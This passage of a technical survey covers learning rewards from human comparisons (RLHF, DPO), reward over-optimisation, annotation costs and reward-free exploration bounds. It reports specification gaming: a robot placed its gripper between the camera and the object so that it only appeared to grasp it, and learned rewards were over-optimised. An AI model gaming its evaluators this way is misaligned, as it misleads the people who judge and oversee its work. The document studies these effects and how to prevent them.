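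To choose its questions, the program trains three reward networks on different random samples of the answers. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the networks' predictions differ most. A pair for which they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 goes to the person before one for which they all predict 0.8. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still describes data collection as a "critical bottleneck" and proposes another rule for choosing questions.

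### Robots and Atari games with the reward hidden

The backflip has no agreed score, so Christiano and colleagues tested the method on standard tasks whose rewards they hid from the agent. They blanked out the score on Atari screens. They kept episodes running when the robot fell over, since ending them early would have given the agent information about the goal. Contractors gave most of the feedback, and the researchers compared it with artificial feedback that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

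On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for steps that usually lead to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than artificial ones because the contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

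The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game.

| Game | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 artificial comparisons |
| Seaquest | Close with artificial comparisons, but slower |
| Qbert | Close with artificial comparisons, but human ones failed to get past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement, but never equal |
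| Enduro | Better with human comparisons |

In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. The contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from. In Qbert, short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

In these tests, each task had one run with human feedback, and one of the researchers gave that feedback for two of the robot tasks. The contractors had instructions from people who knew the true reward. For Hopper's standard task, the contractors had to prefer movement to the right and use height to break ties. The benchmarks therefore show that comparisons can convey a reward somebody already knows. The backflip is closer to the intended use, but the only way to judge it is by whether it looks right.

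Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 comparisons paid at the US minimum wage. Specifying the reward therefore cost more than learning the policy, even without counting the researchers' time.

### Behaviour that only looked right

One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped, because the raters' answers were wrong.

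A different failure occurred in Pong when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the reward network has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has received no feedback, and its estimates may be too high. Raters could have recognised this fault immediately, so continuing to ask them for comparisons during training is a good remedy.

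### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Active reward learning means choosing the questions most informative about the reward. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) separate it from exploration. Their agent first explores with no reward and records what it finds. It then selects some of the recorded states and actions, and a person labels each action "good" or "bad". The agent plans using the reward learned from these labels and the data it has already recorded.

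For each new question, the program picks the state and action on which two candidate models of the person's answers can differ most while nearly agreeing on the questions already selected. This calculation doesn't use the answers, so the person can receive all the questions in one batch.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of questions needed is at most of order

H × dim² / Δ²,

where H is the number of steps in an episode and dim measures the complexity of the candidate models. For linear models, dim is roughly the number of features. Δ measures how reliably the person answers. It is 0.3 for someone who is right at least 80% of the time on every question, and 0.05 for someone who is right 55% of the time. Going from the first person to the second multiplies the bound by 36.

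The bound on the number of questions doesn't depend on how close to optimal the final policy must be, although getting closer takes more exploration. Every true reward is 0 or 1, so once the estimated probability of a "good" answer is on the correct side of one half, rounding it gives exactly the right reward. In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when questions were chosen without active learning.

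Kong and Yang's agent explores widely before anyone answers, so asking everything in one batch should avoid the mistake in Pong, where the early clips came from an agent that had seen little of the game. But their guarantee covers only small environments and larger ones with a particular linear structure, and Atari games may fit neither description. The guarantee also requires the set of candidate models to include one that describes the person correctly. Judging single steps may be awkward, since Christiano and colleagues found that single frames required many more comparisons than clips did.

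### Fitting the policy directly

Developers of language models use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x. A reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the language model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

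Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The derivation starts from a known formula for the best policy:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss for a comparison in which the person prefers y₁ becomes

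−log σ( β log[ π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log[ π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Every term is a probability that the two language models can compute, so direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons without reinforcement learning.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. If people prefer A 73% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's. With β = 0.5, A is e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely as B under the best policy, so their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. We can recover the reward from these probabilities as 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5) = 0.28 for A and, by the same formula, −0.72 for B, which again differ by 1.

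The reward is therefore implicit. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward the Bradley–Terry model allows, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect the best policy. Sun and van der Schaar likewise list DPO among the methods with a learned reward. The designer doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, but still has to supply comparisons, a starting model and a value for β.

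In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of forum posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time when judged by GPT-4, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in the study had six billion parameters, and the researchers did not determine whether too much optimisation would worsen the results.

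### When a higher predicted reward makes things worse

A learned reward is accurate only near the behaviour that people compared. As a policy moves further from that behaviour to raise the predicted reward, its true quality first improves, then stalls and eventually falls, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so that the true reward was known.

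DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods follow the curve found for separate reward models, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to DPO's). With α = 2 and β = 1, quality peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to its starting level at d = 7.4. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same rise and fall in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one.

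More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The logarithm has a simple source. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and if quality follows a bell curve, the best of n answers is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that developers should let K grow in proportion to log M, since a larger K invites over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data.

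Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57%. These results are much stronger evidence against linear growth than for the square root. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and the researchers left testing with human preferences to future work.

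### The price of a comparison

Comparing two written answers takes longer than comparing two short clips, and recent estimates of the cost vary widely.

| Estimate | Per comparison | For 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: Atari clips at minimum wage | $0.007 | $6.50 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*: trained annotators | $0.10–$0.70 | $90–$630 |
| *Human or Synthetic?*: crowdworkers | $1.30–$1.55 | $1,170–$1,395 |
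| *Human or Synthetic?*: language models | $0.010–$0.019 | $9–$17 |

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, over about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) bases its crowdworker figure on wages reported in 2022 and counts only labour. Its lower figure is for answers both written and labelled by machine, and it does not show whether the machine's choices match what people want.

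The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. Reusing people's answers can reduce this cost. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) spreads a limited number of comparisons over many training tasks, so that the resulting policy needs only a few more to learn a new task. The Skywork researchers instead had people check fewer than 500,000 pairs and used automatic methods to curate tens of millions more. They report that careful selection improved their reward models more than volume did.

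Paying for more answers doesn't help if the answers don't reflect preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot, especially on questions of value. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 50–50 split would count as evidence that two options are equally good, even if half the raters had strong views and the rest were guessing.

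## Exploring a small environment before any reward is given

Designers who write rewards by hand usually revise them after watching the trained agent, and each revision normally requires retraining on new data. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) prove that in any environment with a finite number of states, an agent can instead collect its data once, with no reward, and reuse it for every reward the designer tries later. In the worst case, this takes about S times as much data as learning with one known reward, where S is the number of states. Kong and Yang's agent relies on the same idea, exploring before anyone labels its actions.

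### Two phases

In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an MDP without a reward function (MDP\R) for K episodes of H steps each and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. In the planning phase, the designer supplies a reward function with values between 0 and 1. Without acting in the environment again, the agent must then compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. The designer can supply any number of reward functions, and can write each one after seeing the policies computed for the earlier ones. K measures how much exploration the method needs.

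Jin and colleagues were also motivated by the lack of guidance in earlier work on how to collect data that cover an environment well. Existing algorithms for computing good policies from recorded data assume such coverage, and acting at random is not enough to provide it. Suppose an agent has to choose correctly between two doors ten times in a row to reach the last room of a building. If it chooses at random, it gets there in one episode out of 1,024 on average. With 30 such choices, it succeeds about once in a billion episodes.

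### Learning to reach every state

The method of Jin and colleagues has five steps, the first three in the exploration phase and the last two in the planning phase.

1. For each state s and each step h, create an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward for a fixed number of episodes. The best policy for it is the one most likely to be in s at step h.
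2. Put all the policies from these runs into a pool, but change each one so that it picks a random action when it arrives at its target.
3. Repeatedly draw a policy from the pool at random and record an episode with it.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting. If the agent took action a in state s 200 times and landed in s′ 50 times, the estimate of P(s′ | s, a) is 0.25.
5. When the designer supplies a reward, solve the estimated MDP with value iteration or another planning method.

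A program can generate the artificial rewards from the list of states, so the designer doesn't have to write them by hand. An environment with 100 states and 10 steps has 1,000 of them.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, and the agent can't learn much about those. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has five states. The agent starts in s₀ and stays forever in whichever other state it enters. It can easily reach s₁ and s₃. Its best chance of reaching s₂ is one in a million, and it can never reach s₄. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy has at least a threshold probability of reaching it at that step. With a threshold of one in 100,000, s₁ and s₃ are significant, and s₂ and s₄ are not.

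The agent would need about a million episodes to see s₂ once, but it loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Even if s₂ gave the maximum reward of 1 for ten steps, it would add only 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 to the agent's expected total reward.

The same argument works for all insignificant states together. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at ε/(2SH²). With 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible return, the threshold is 0.000005. Summed over all states and steps, this gives any policy at most a 0.5% chance per episode of entering an insignificant state. An error there can change the return by at most 10, so these states contribute at most 0.05 to the error in a policy's value, which is half of ε.

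### Why one set of recordings works for every reward

Jin and colleagues prove that the recordings include each pair of a significant state and an action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could visit that pair, where A is the number of actions. The factor SH is the number of targets in the pool, and A comes from picking a random action at the target. The 2 comes from step 1, where each run reaches its target at least half as often as the best policy would.

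In the example, with four actions, 2SAH is 8,000. If some policy takes a given action in a given state in half of its episodes, the recordings contain that pair in at least one episode in 16,000, or 25,000 episodes in 400 million.

The agent will know the rewards in the planning phase, so to calculate a policy's expected return it only has to estimate how likely the policy is to collect each one. Errors in the estimated transitions from a state affect this calculation only to the extent that the policy visits that state, and the agent has many examples of transitions from any state that a policy can visit often. Jin and colleagues show that the estimated model therefore gives every policy a value within ε of the true one, under every reward function.

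This is enough for planning. Suppose ε is 0.1 and policy X looks slightly better than policy Y in the estimated model. The estimate may be 0.1 too high for X and 0.1 too low for Y, so X's true value is at most 0.2 below Y's. Jin and colleagues allow another ε for approximate planning methods, which makes the total loss at most 3ε. The designer can compensate by aiming for a smaller ε.

### Where the extra factor of S comes from

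Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes are:

- SAH²/ε² to learn a policy for one known reward.
- At least S²AH²/ε² in the worst case to prepare for any reward.
- H⁵S²A/ε² for Jin and colleagues' algorithm, when ε is very small.

The second and third expressions depend on S, A and ε in the same way, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of S.

The factor of S arises because the designer may choose a reward that happens to expose the agent's errors. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. It has seen each room about 100 times, give or take 10. If the designer named 50 rewarding rooms in advance, most of the errors cancel, and the estimated chance of entering a rewarding room is off by about 0.4 percentage points on average. But if the designer chooses the 50 rooms afterwards and happens to pick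 the ones the agent has seen too often, the errors add up to about 4 points. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so making the second error as small as the first takes 100 times as many trials, a factor equal to the number of rooms, S.

An agent that knows the reward needs only one number for each action, the expected value of the next state, but without the reward it needs the whole distribution over next states.

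Jin and colleagues' proof begins with a single state where the agent has to learn nearly uniform probabilities of moving to many other states, which requires about SA/ε² episodes. They then place about S such states at the end of a branching path, and use rewards that force the agent to go to a particular one and act well there. Since the rewards could favor any of these states, the agent has to learn them all, which adds the second factor of S. The factor of H² comes from letting the agent collect rewards for many steps after the move.

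### How many revisions repay the exploration

With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the rate for one known reward is

100 × 4 × 10² / 0.1² = 4 million episodes,

and the rate for any reward is 100 times higher, at 400 million. For a robot that completes one episode per second, this is the difference between 46 days and nearly 13 years.

Training from scratch for each of 100 rewards also takes 400 million episodes. Exploring first therefore takes fewer episodes in total when the designer has more than 100 rewards, or more than S in general, because no reward needs further episodes after exploration. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes reward-free exploration as an upfront effort that the designer spreads over many tasks.

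A hundred revisions is a lot, since even a full Eureka search, in which a language model writes the rewards, takes only 40 training runs. At 4 million episodes per run, the search uses 160 million episodes, less than half as many as exploring first.

The break-even point is only approximate, however, and depends on how confident the designer wants to be. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) gives bounds that include δ, the probability of failure. The rate for one reward is multiplied by log(1/δ), and the rate for any reward contains log(1/δ) + S in place of one factor of S. At 95% confidence, log(1/δ) is about 3, so the ratio between the rates is 103/3, or about 34 instead of 100. The 40 rewards of the Eureka search would then be just enough. Constants that the theory ignores could easily move the break-even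 point in either direction.

The comparison also assumes that the designer throws away all data between revisions. Two versions of a driving reward usually send the car to many of the same places, so recordings made for the first would reduce the new data needed to retrain for the second. This raises the break-even point. But designers don't choose rewards to exploit an agent's errors, so the agent may need far fewer than 400 million episodes to handle the rewards they write.

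### A list of rewards written in advance

Exploring first is much cheaper if the designer can list the possible rewards beforehand. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that explores without a reward and then has to find a good policy for each of N tasks. They prove that the number of episodes must grow at least as

log(N) × SAH²/ε².

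For 40 tasks this is about 15 million episodes in the example, compared with 160 million for 40 separate runs. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent. Because the logarithm grows very slowly, a list of that length would raise the number of episodes only to about 34 million.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, UCBZero, is a version of Q-learning that treats every reward as zero during exploration. It starts by giving every state-action pair the highest possible value, H. Each time the agent tries an action, the algorithm moves that action's value towards the estimated value of the next state plus a bonus, which shrinks with repeated visits. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, so it heads for states it has seldom visited, including ones several steps away.

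After exploration, the algorithm replays the recorded data for each task, using that task's rewards and smaller bonuses. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error for every task is at most the optimism left over from exploration. Once the exploration values are small, the error is therefore small for all N tasks.

UCBZero needs at most about log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² episodes. This is far above the lower bound, but apart from the logarithm it matches the rate for the ordinary single-task algorithm UCBZero is based on. Exploring first takes fewer episodes than running that algorithm once per task when there are about two or more tasks.

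The guarantee covers all N tasks together, so the designer can try them in any order and choose the next one after seeing the last result. But it doesn't cover rewards that weren't on the list. A designer considering ten values for each of four weights can list all 10,000 combinations. If the designer then watches the agent and realises that the reward needs a new term, they have to collect more data for it or explore enough to get the stronger guarantee.

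The two guarantees match when the list of rewards is extremely long. With 100 states, log(N) reaches 100 only when N is about 3 × 10⁴³, and Jin and colleagues' lower bound does use a number of rewards that grows exponentially with S.

Zhang and colleagues also make the problem harder in one respect, because their agent sees only noisy samples of each task's reward on the recorded steps, whereas Jin and colleagues give it the whole reward function. With enough tasks, the samples for at least one will be misleading by chance, so no amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. If the agent receives the true reward functions, UCBZero also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

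### Going where the model is least certain

Jin and colleagues' algorithm wastes a lot of data by running a separate learner for every state and step. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, replace these runs with a single calculation of how wrong the agent's values could be. With no discounting, their bound on the error for action a in state s at step h is

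E_h(s, a) = min{ H − h, (H − h)√(2β/n) + Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b) }.

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state at that step, P̂ is the estimated transition probability, and β grows slowly with n. The first part of the sum is the uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the uncertainty about everything after it. With high probability, the bound holds for every policy and every reward function.

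The agent always takes the action with the largest bound. It stops exploring when the bound at the starting state falls to ε/2. Each policy's estimated value is then off by at most ε/2, so a comparison of two policies is off by at most ε. Kaufmann and colleagues call the algorithm RF-UCRL and note that it closely resembles one Fiechter published in 1994 for learning with a single reward.

Ménard and colleagues improved the bound by another factor of H with an algorithm called RF-Express. Its exploration bonuses shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of visits, rather than the usual 1/√n. Faster algorithms for a known reward estimate how much the value of the next state varies, which is impossible without the reward. Ménard and colleagues found a way to control this variation using only the transition probabilities.

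They suspected that their dependence on H was the best possible when the transition probabilities can change from step to step. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved this in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, with a lower bound of H³S²A/ε². They changed Jin and colleagues' construction so that the agent can wait in the start state, the probabilities it faces differ at each step, and the reward requires it to leave at a particular step. The agent doesn't know that step in advance, so it has to learn about H sets of probabilities instead of one.

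The 400 million in the break-even calculation is the right rate when the probabilities stay the same throughout the episode. According to Ridel and Cohen, an algorithm that Zhang, Du and Ji published in 2021 achieves this rate.

The table gives the proven guarantees for transitions that can change from step to step, again omitting constants and logarithms. The last column uses the same 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1. For one known reward, the corresponding figure is 40 million episodes.

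| Algorithm | Rewards covered | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Any | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 40 quadrillion |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Any | H⁴S²A/ε² | 40 billion |
| Ménard and colleagues | Any | H³S²A/ε² | 4 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | List of N | log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² | 4 billion × log(N) |
| Ridel and Cohen | List of moderate size | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 4 billion |

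Quoting only the leading term can be misleading. In the first row, Jin and colleagues' leading term is 400 billion, but their second term is 100,000 times larger. The leading term is the larger of the two only when ε is below one millionth.

Ridel and Cohen's guarantee for a list has the same problem, though to a much smaller degree. Its leading term is 40 million, the same as for a single known reward, but its second term adds 4 billion. At this accuracy, it is therefore no better than Ménard and colleagues' guarantee for every possible reward. The list has an advantage when the designer needs more accuracy. With ε = 0.01, it takes about 44 billion episodes, compared with 400 billion for every possible reward, but the number is smaller by the full factor of S only when ε is well below 0.001. The best earlier result for a list is much weaker, with a second term about 64 million times larger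 in the example. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap remains when the designer needs only moderate accuracy, and they tested none of this in experiments.

Other recent work reduces the waiting time instead of the number of episodes. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) considers many agents exploring copies of the same environment at once. They can learn the dynamics in H rounds (ten in the example), and the number of agents required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This helps when a simulator can run many copies, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a laboratory with one robot.

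### Spreading visits evenly

Another approach is to look for a single policy that visits the states as evenly as possible. Hazan and colleagues proposed this in 2018, before Jin and colleagues defined the two-phase problem. Their algorithm searches for the policy whose distribution over states has the highest entropy. In a building with two rooms, spending half the time in each gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33.

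Jin and colleagues object that the algorithm only approximately maximizes entropy, so its policy may never visit an important state, although they accept that a policy with exactly the highest entropy would cover the environment about as well as theirs. A policy that divides its time equally among 100 states has an entropy of log 100 = 4.605. If it skips one state and divides its time equally among the other 99, the entropy is log 99 = 4.595. The difference is only 0.01, or about 1/S for S states, but the reward might be in the skipped state.

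The error must therefore be of order 1/S or smaller. Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the average logarithm of the visit frequencies instead of the entropy. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm needs about S²A/error³ episodes, ignoring the discount factor, so an error of 1/S requires about S⁵A episodes. With 100 states and four actions, that is 40 billion episodes just to find the exploration policy. This figure excludes the data needed to estimate the transitions, because Hazan and colleagues didn't show how to use the policy for planning.

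The S⁵ figure is weaker evidence against maximum entropy than it may seem, because Jin and colleagues prove only that about S⁵ episodes are enough, and say that a sharper analysis might lower the number. Ridel and Cohen later cite the result as showing that the method "requires" this many episodes, which is a stronger claim than Jin and colleagues made.

Ridel and Cohen instead maximise the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities, with one term for each combination of state, action and step. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so a policy that never visits a reachable state scores minus infinity. In the two-room building, log p + log(1 − p) is highest at p = ½, as with entropy. In general, the ratios of any other policy's visit probabilities to those of the best exploration policy for this measure add up to at most SAH, the number of combinations. The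 average ratio is therefore at most 1, which is the kind of coverage that planning needs.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so the agent can't solve this problem directly. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm approximates the solution by giving each combination a reward of 1/(c + number of visits so far), where c is a constant, and updating these rewards after every episode. It uses a single continuous run instead of the many separate runs in earlier methods, which reduces the second term in the table.

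### Environments with too many states to count

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, and realistic environments have many. A room described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states. With four actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, even the lower bound for exploration that prepares for any reward is then about 40 quadrillion episodes. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call such numbers potentially "unacceptably large in practice".

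One approach replaces the list of states with d features. It models the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a as a weighted sum of the features of s and a, with unknown weights that depend on s′. The agent explores by rewarding itself for actions whose features it hasn't yet seen in enough combinations. It needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states. In the example, that is 100 billion episodes with 10 features. Ménard and colleagues' bound is lower for environments with fewer than about 500 states, and the feature-based bound is lower for larger ones.

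The designer then has to supply features that describe how the environment behaves. Later rewards must be weighted sums of the same features, so the agent is no longer prepared for every possible reward. A designer who chooses the features before knowing the task may leave out something the task depends on, just as Abbeel and Ng's driving features left out lane changes.

Wang and colleagues also show that a weaker assumption isn't enough. If the features can express the value of each action under the best policy but not the transitions, reward-free exploration can require exponentially many episodes, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. With a known reward, the same kind of environment needs only polynomially many. The exponential requirement also disappears if the agent has a simulator that it can start from any state.

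Steier warns against applying the linear bounds to features from an arbitrary neural network, because the assumptions will probably fail and the guarantee will give false confidence. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to broader classes of functions and includes a version without rewards. Its agent rarely changes its policy, which is useful in fields such as health care, where people may have to test each new policy for safety before using it.

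### Dangerous states and wrong rewards

An agent exploring without a reward gets no signal that a state is harmful. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that agents that explore at random may repeat unsafe actions, particularly on real robots. Reward-free exploration can be worse because it steers the agent towards dangerous states as well as safe ones. If one of the 100 states is "the car has crashed", Jin and colleagues' algorithm trains policies to reach it at each of the ten steps, and about 1% of all episodes use those policies. The designer could forbid certain actions or penalise crashes during exploration, but would then have to specify part of the reward before exploration starts.

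The method also leaves the designer to write the reward, though it makes trying one out much faster. Solving the example MDP takes about 400,000 multiplications, a fraction of a second on a computer, so a designer could test hundreds of rewards in an afternoon. The designer can also use the estimated model to predict how each policy will behave. If entering the crash state gives a reward of 1, a policy's value is its crash rate, which the model predicts to within ε. With ε = 0.1, however, a car that never crashes and one that crashes on every tenth trip could have the same predicted crash rate. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take 10,000 times as many episodes.

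A designer who knows the environment perfectly can still write the wrong reward. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward their participants wrote, so poor exploration can't explain why more than half of those rewards failed in the harder layout.

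## A humanoid trained before it is told its task

An agent that has explored without a reward still has to solve a planning problem each time a designer supplies a new reward. With 100 states this takes a fraction of a second, but a simulated human body has far too many states to list. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes the body's pose, rotation and velocities with 358 numbers and each action with 69. Its agent, Meta Motivo, learns to control the body before anyone gives it a task. A user can then supply a reward function, a pose to reach or a recorded movement to copy, and the agent begins acting within seconds, with no further training. Researchers call this "zero-shot" control.

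### Counting visits before the rewards are known

The method relies on the successor measure, the discounted number of visits to each state. For a policy π, an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π makes

M(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π)

discounted visits to state s′. In the two-room world, where the discount is 0.9, an agent that goes left is in room L from the next step onwards. It makes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to L and none to R.

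| Action at the start | Visits to L | Visits to R |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 9 |

The agent can learn this table without a reward. Suppose the designer later announces a reward of 1 per step in L and 2 per step in R. The value of an action is the number of visits to each room times the reward there, so "left" is worth 9 × 1 = 9 and "right" is worth 9 × 2 = 18. The agent goes right, having learned nothing new about the building. (Tirinzoni and colleagues start the discount one step later, which gives 10 and 20 and the same choice.)

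The agent can learn the table with a version of temporal-difference learning. The number of visits to s′ from the present state is 1 if the agent is in s′, or 0 otherwise, plus γ times the number of visits from the next state. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with that 1 or 0 in place of the reward.

The table is small because the agent makes only one choice. If a door connected the two rooms, the number of visits to L after going left would depend on whether the agent later used the door. Each policy would then need its own table, and a humanoid has infinitely many policies.

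### One vector for each task

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, compress the tables of a whole family of policies into two functions, which neural networks learn. Each policy has a label z, a vector of d numbers. The backward function B(s′) gives d numbers that describe how an agent can reach state s′. The forward function F(s, a, z) gives d numbers that describe where the policy labelled z goes after taking action a in state s. Together they approximate the successor measure:

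M(s, a, s′) ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] × ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. In every state, the policy labelled z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

When a reward function r arrives, the program averages r(s)B(s) over recorded states to get a vector z_r, and the agent follows the policy with that label. The value of an action is the sum of visits times rewards, which equals

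F(s, a, z) · Σₛ′ ρ(s′)r(s′)B(s′) = F(s, a, z) · z_r.

The policy labelled z_r uses exactly this score to choose actions. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own value function, which makes it optimal.

In the two-room world, two numbers per state are enough. If we leave out ρ and the start state, B could be (1, 0) for room L and (0, 1) for room R, and F could be (9, 0) for "left" and (0, 9) for "right". Rewards of 1 and 2 then give z = (1, 2), and the scores are again 9 and 18.

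Other kinds of instruction also become vectors:

- To reach a state g, the agent uses z = B(g), the vector for a reward given only in g.
- To reach g while avoiding certain states, it subtracts a multiple of their B vectors.
- To imitate a demonstration, it uses the average of B over the recorded states.
- To follow a movement frame by frame, it keeps changing z to match the next few frames.
- To pursue two rewards at once, it adds their vectors.

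Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and a version of Ms. Pac-Man with 148 positions as possible goals. With enough dimensions, it matched agents designed specifically to reach goals. Unlike those agents, it could also go to the nearer of two goals, or avoid places that the researchers named only after training.

### What the compression loses

Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward. But *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact pair needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. A body that moves continuously has infinitely many combinations, but in practice the dimension d is at most a few hundred.

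The program treats a reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero. Suppose the building has a third room, C, and the program keeps only one number per state, with B equal to 1 for L, −1 for R and 0 for C. A reward given only in C produces z = 0, so every action scores zero, including those that lead to C. Zheng and colleagues show that, for any d below the required number, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

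People may never want those rewards. Touati and Ollivier expect compression to preserve an environment's broad layout and blur the details. Their maze results fit this, since with 25 dimensions the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

They also prove a bound for imperfect training. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average error in F · B is ε, the policy's return is within 3ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible. With a discount γ of 0.98, the largest possible return is 50, and the quantity that F · B approximates also averages 50. If the error is one third, which is less than 1% of that average, the bound permits the agent to lose the entire return, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the networks are more accurate than that.

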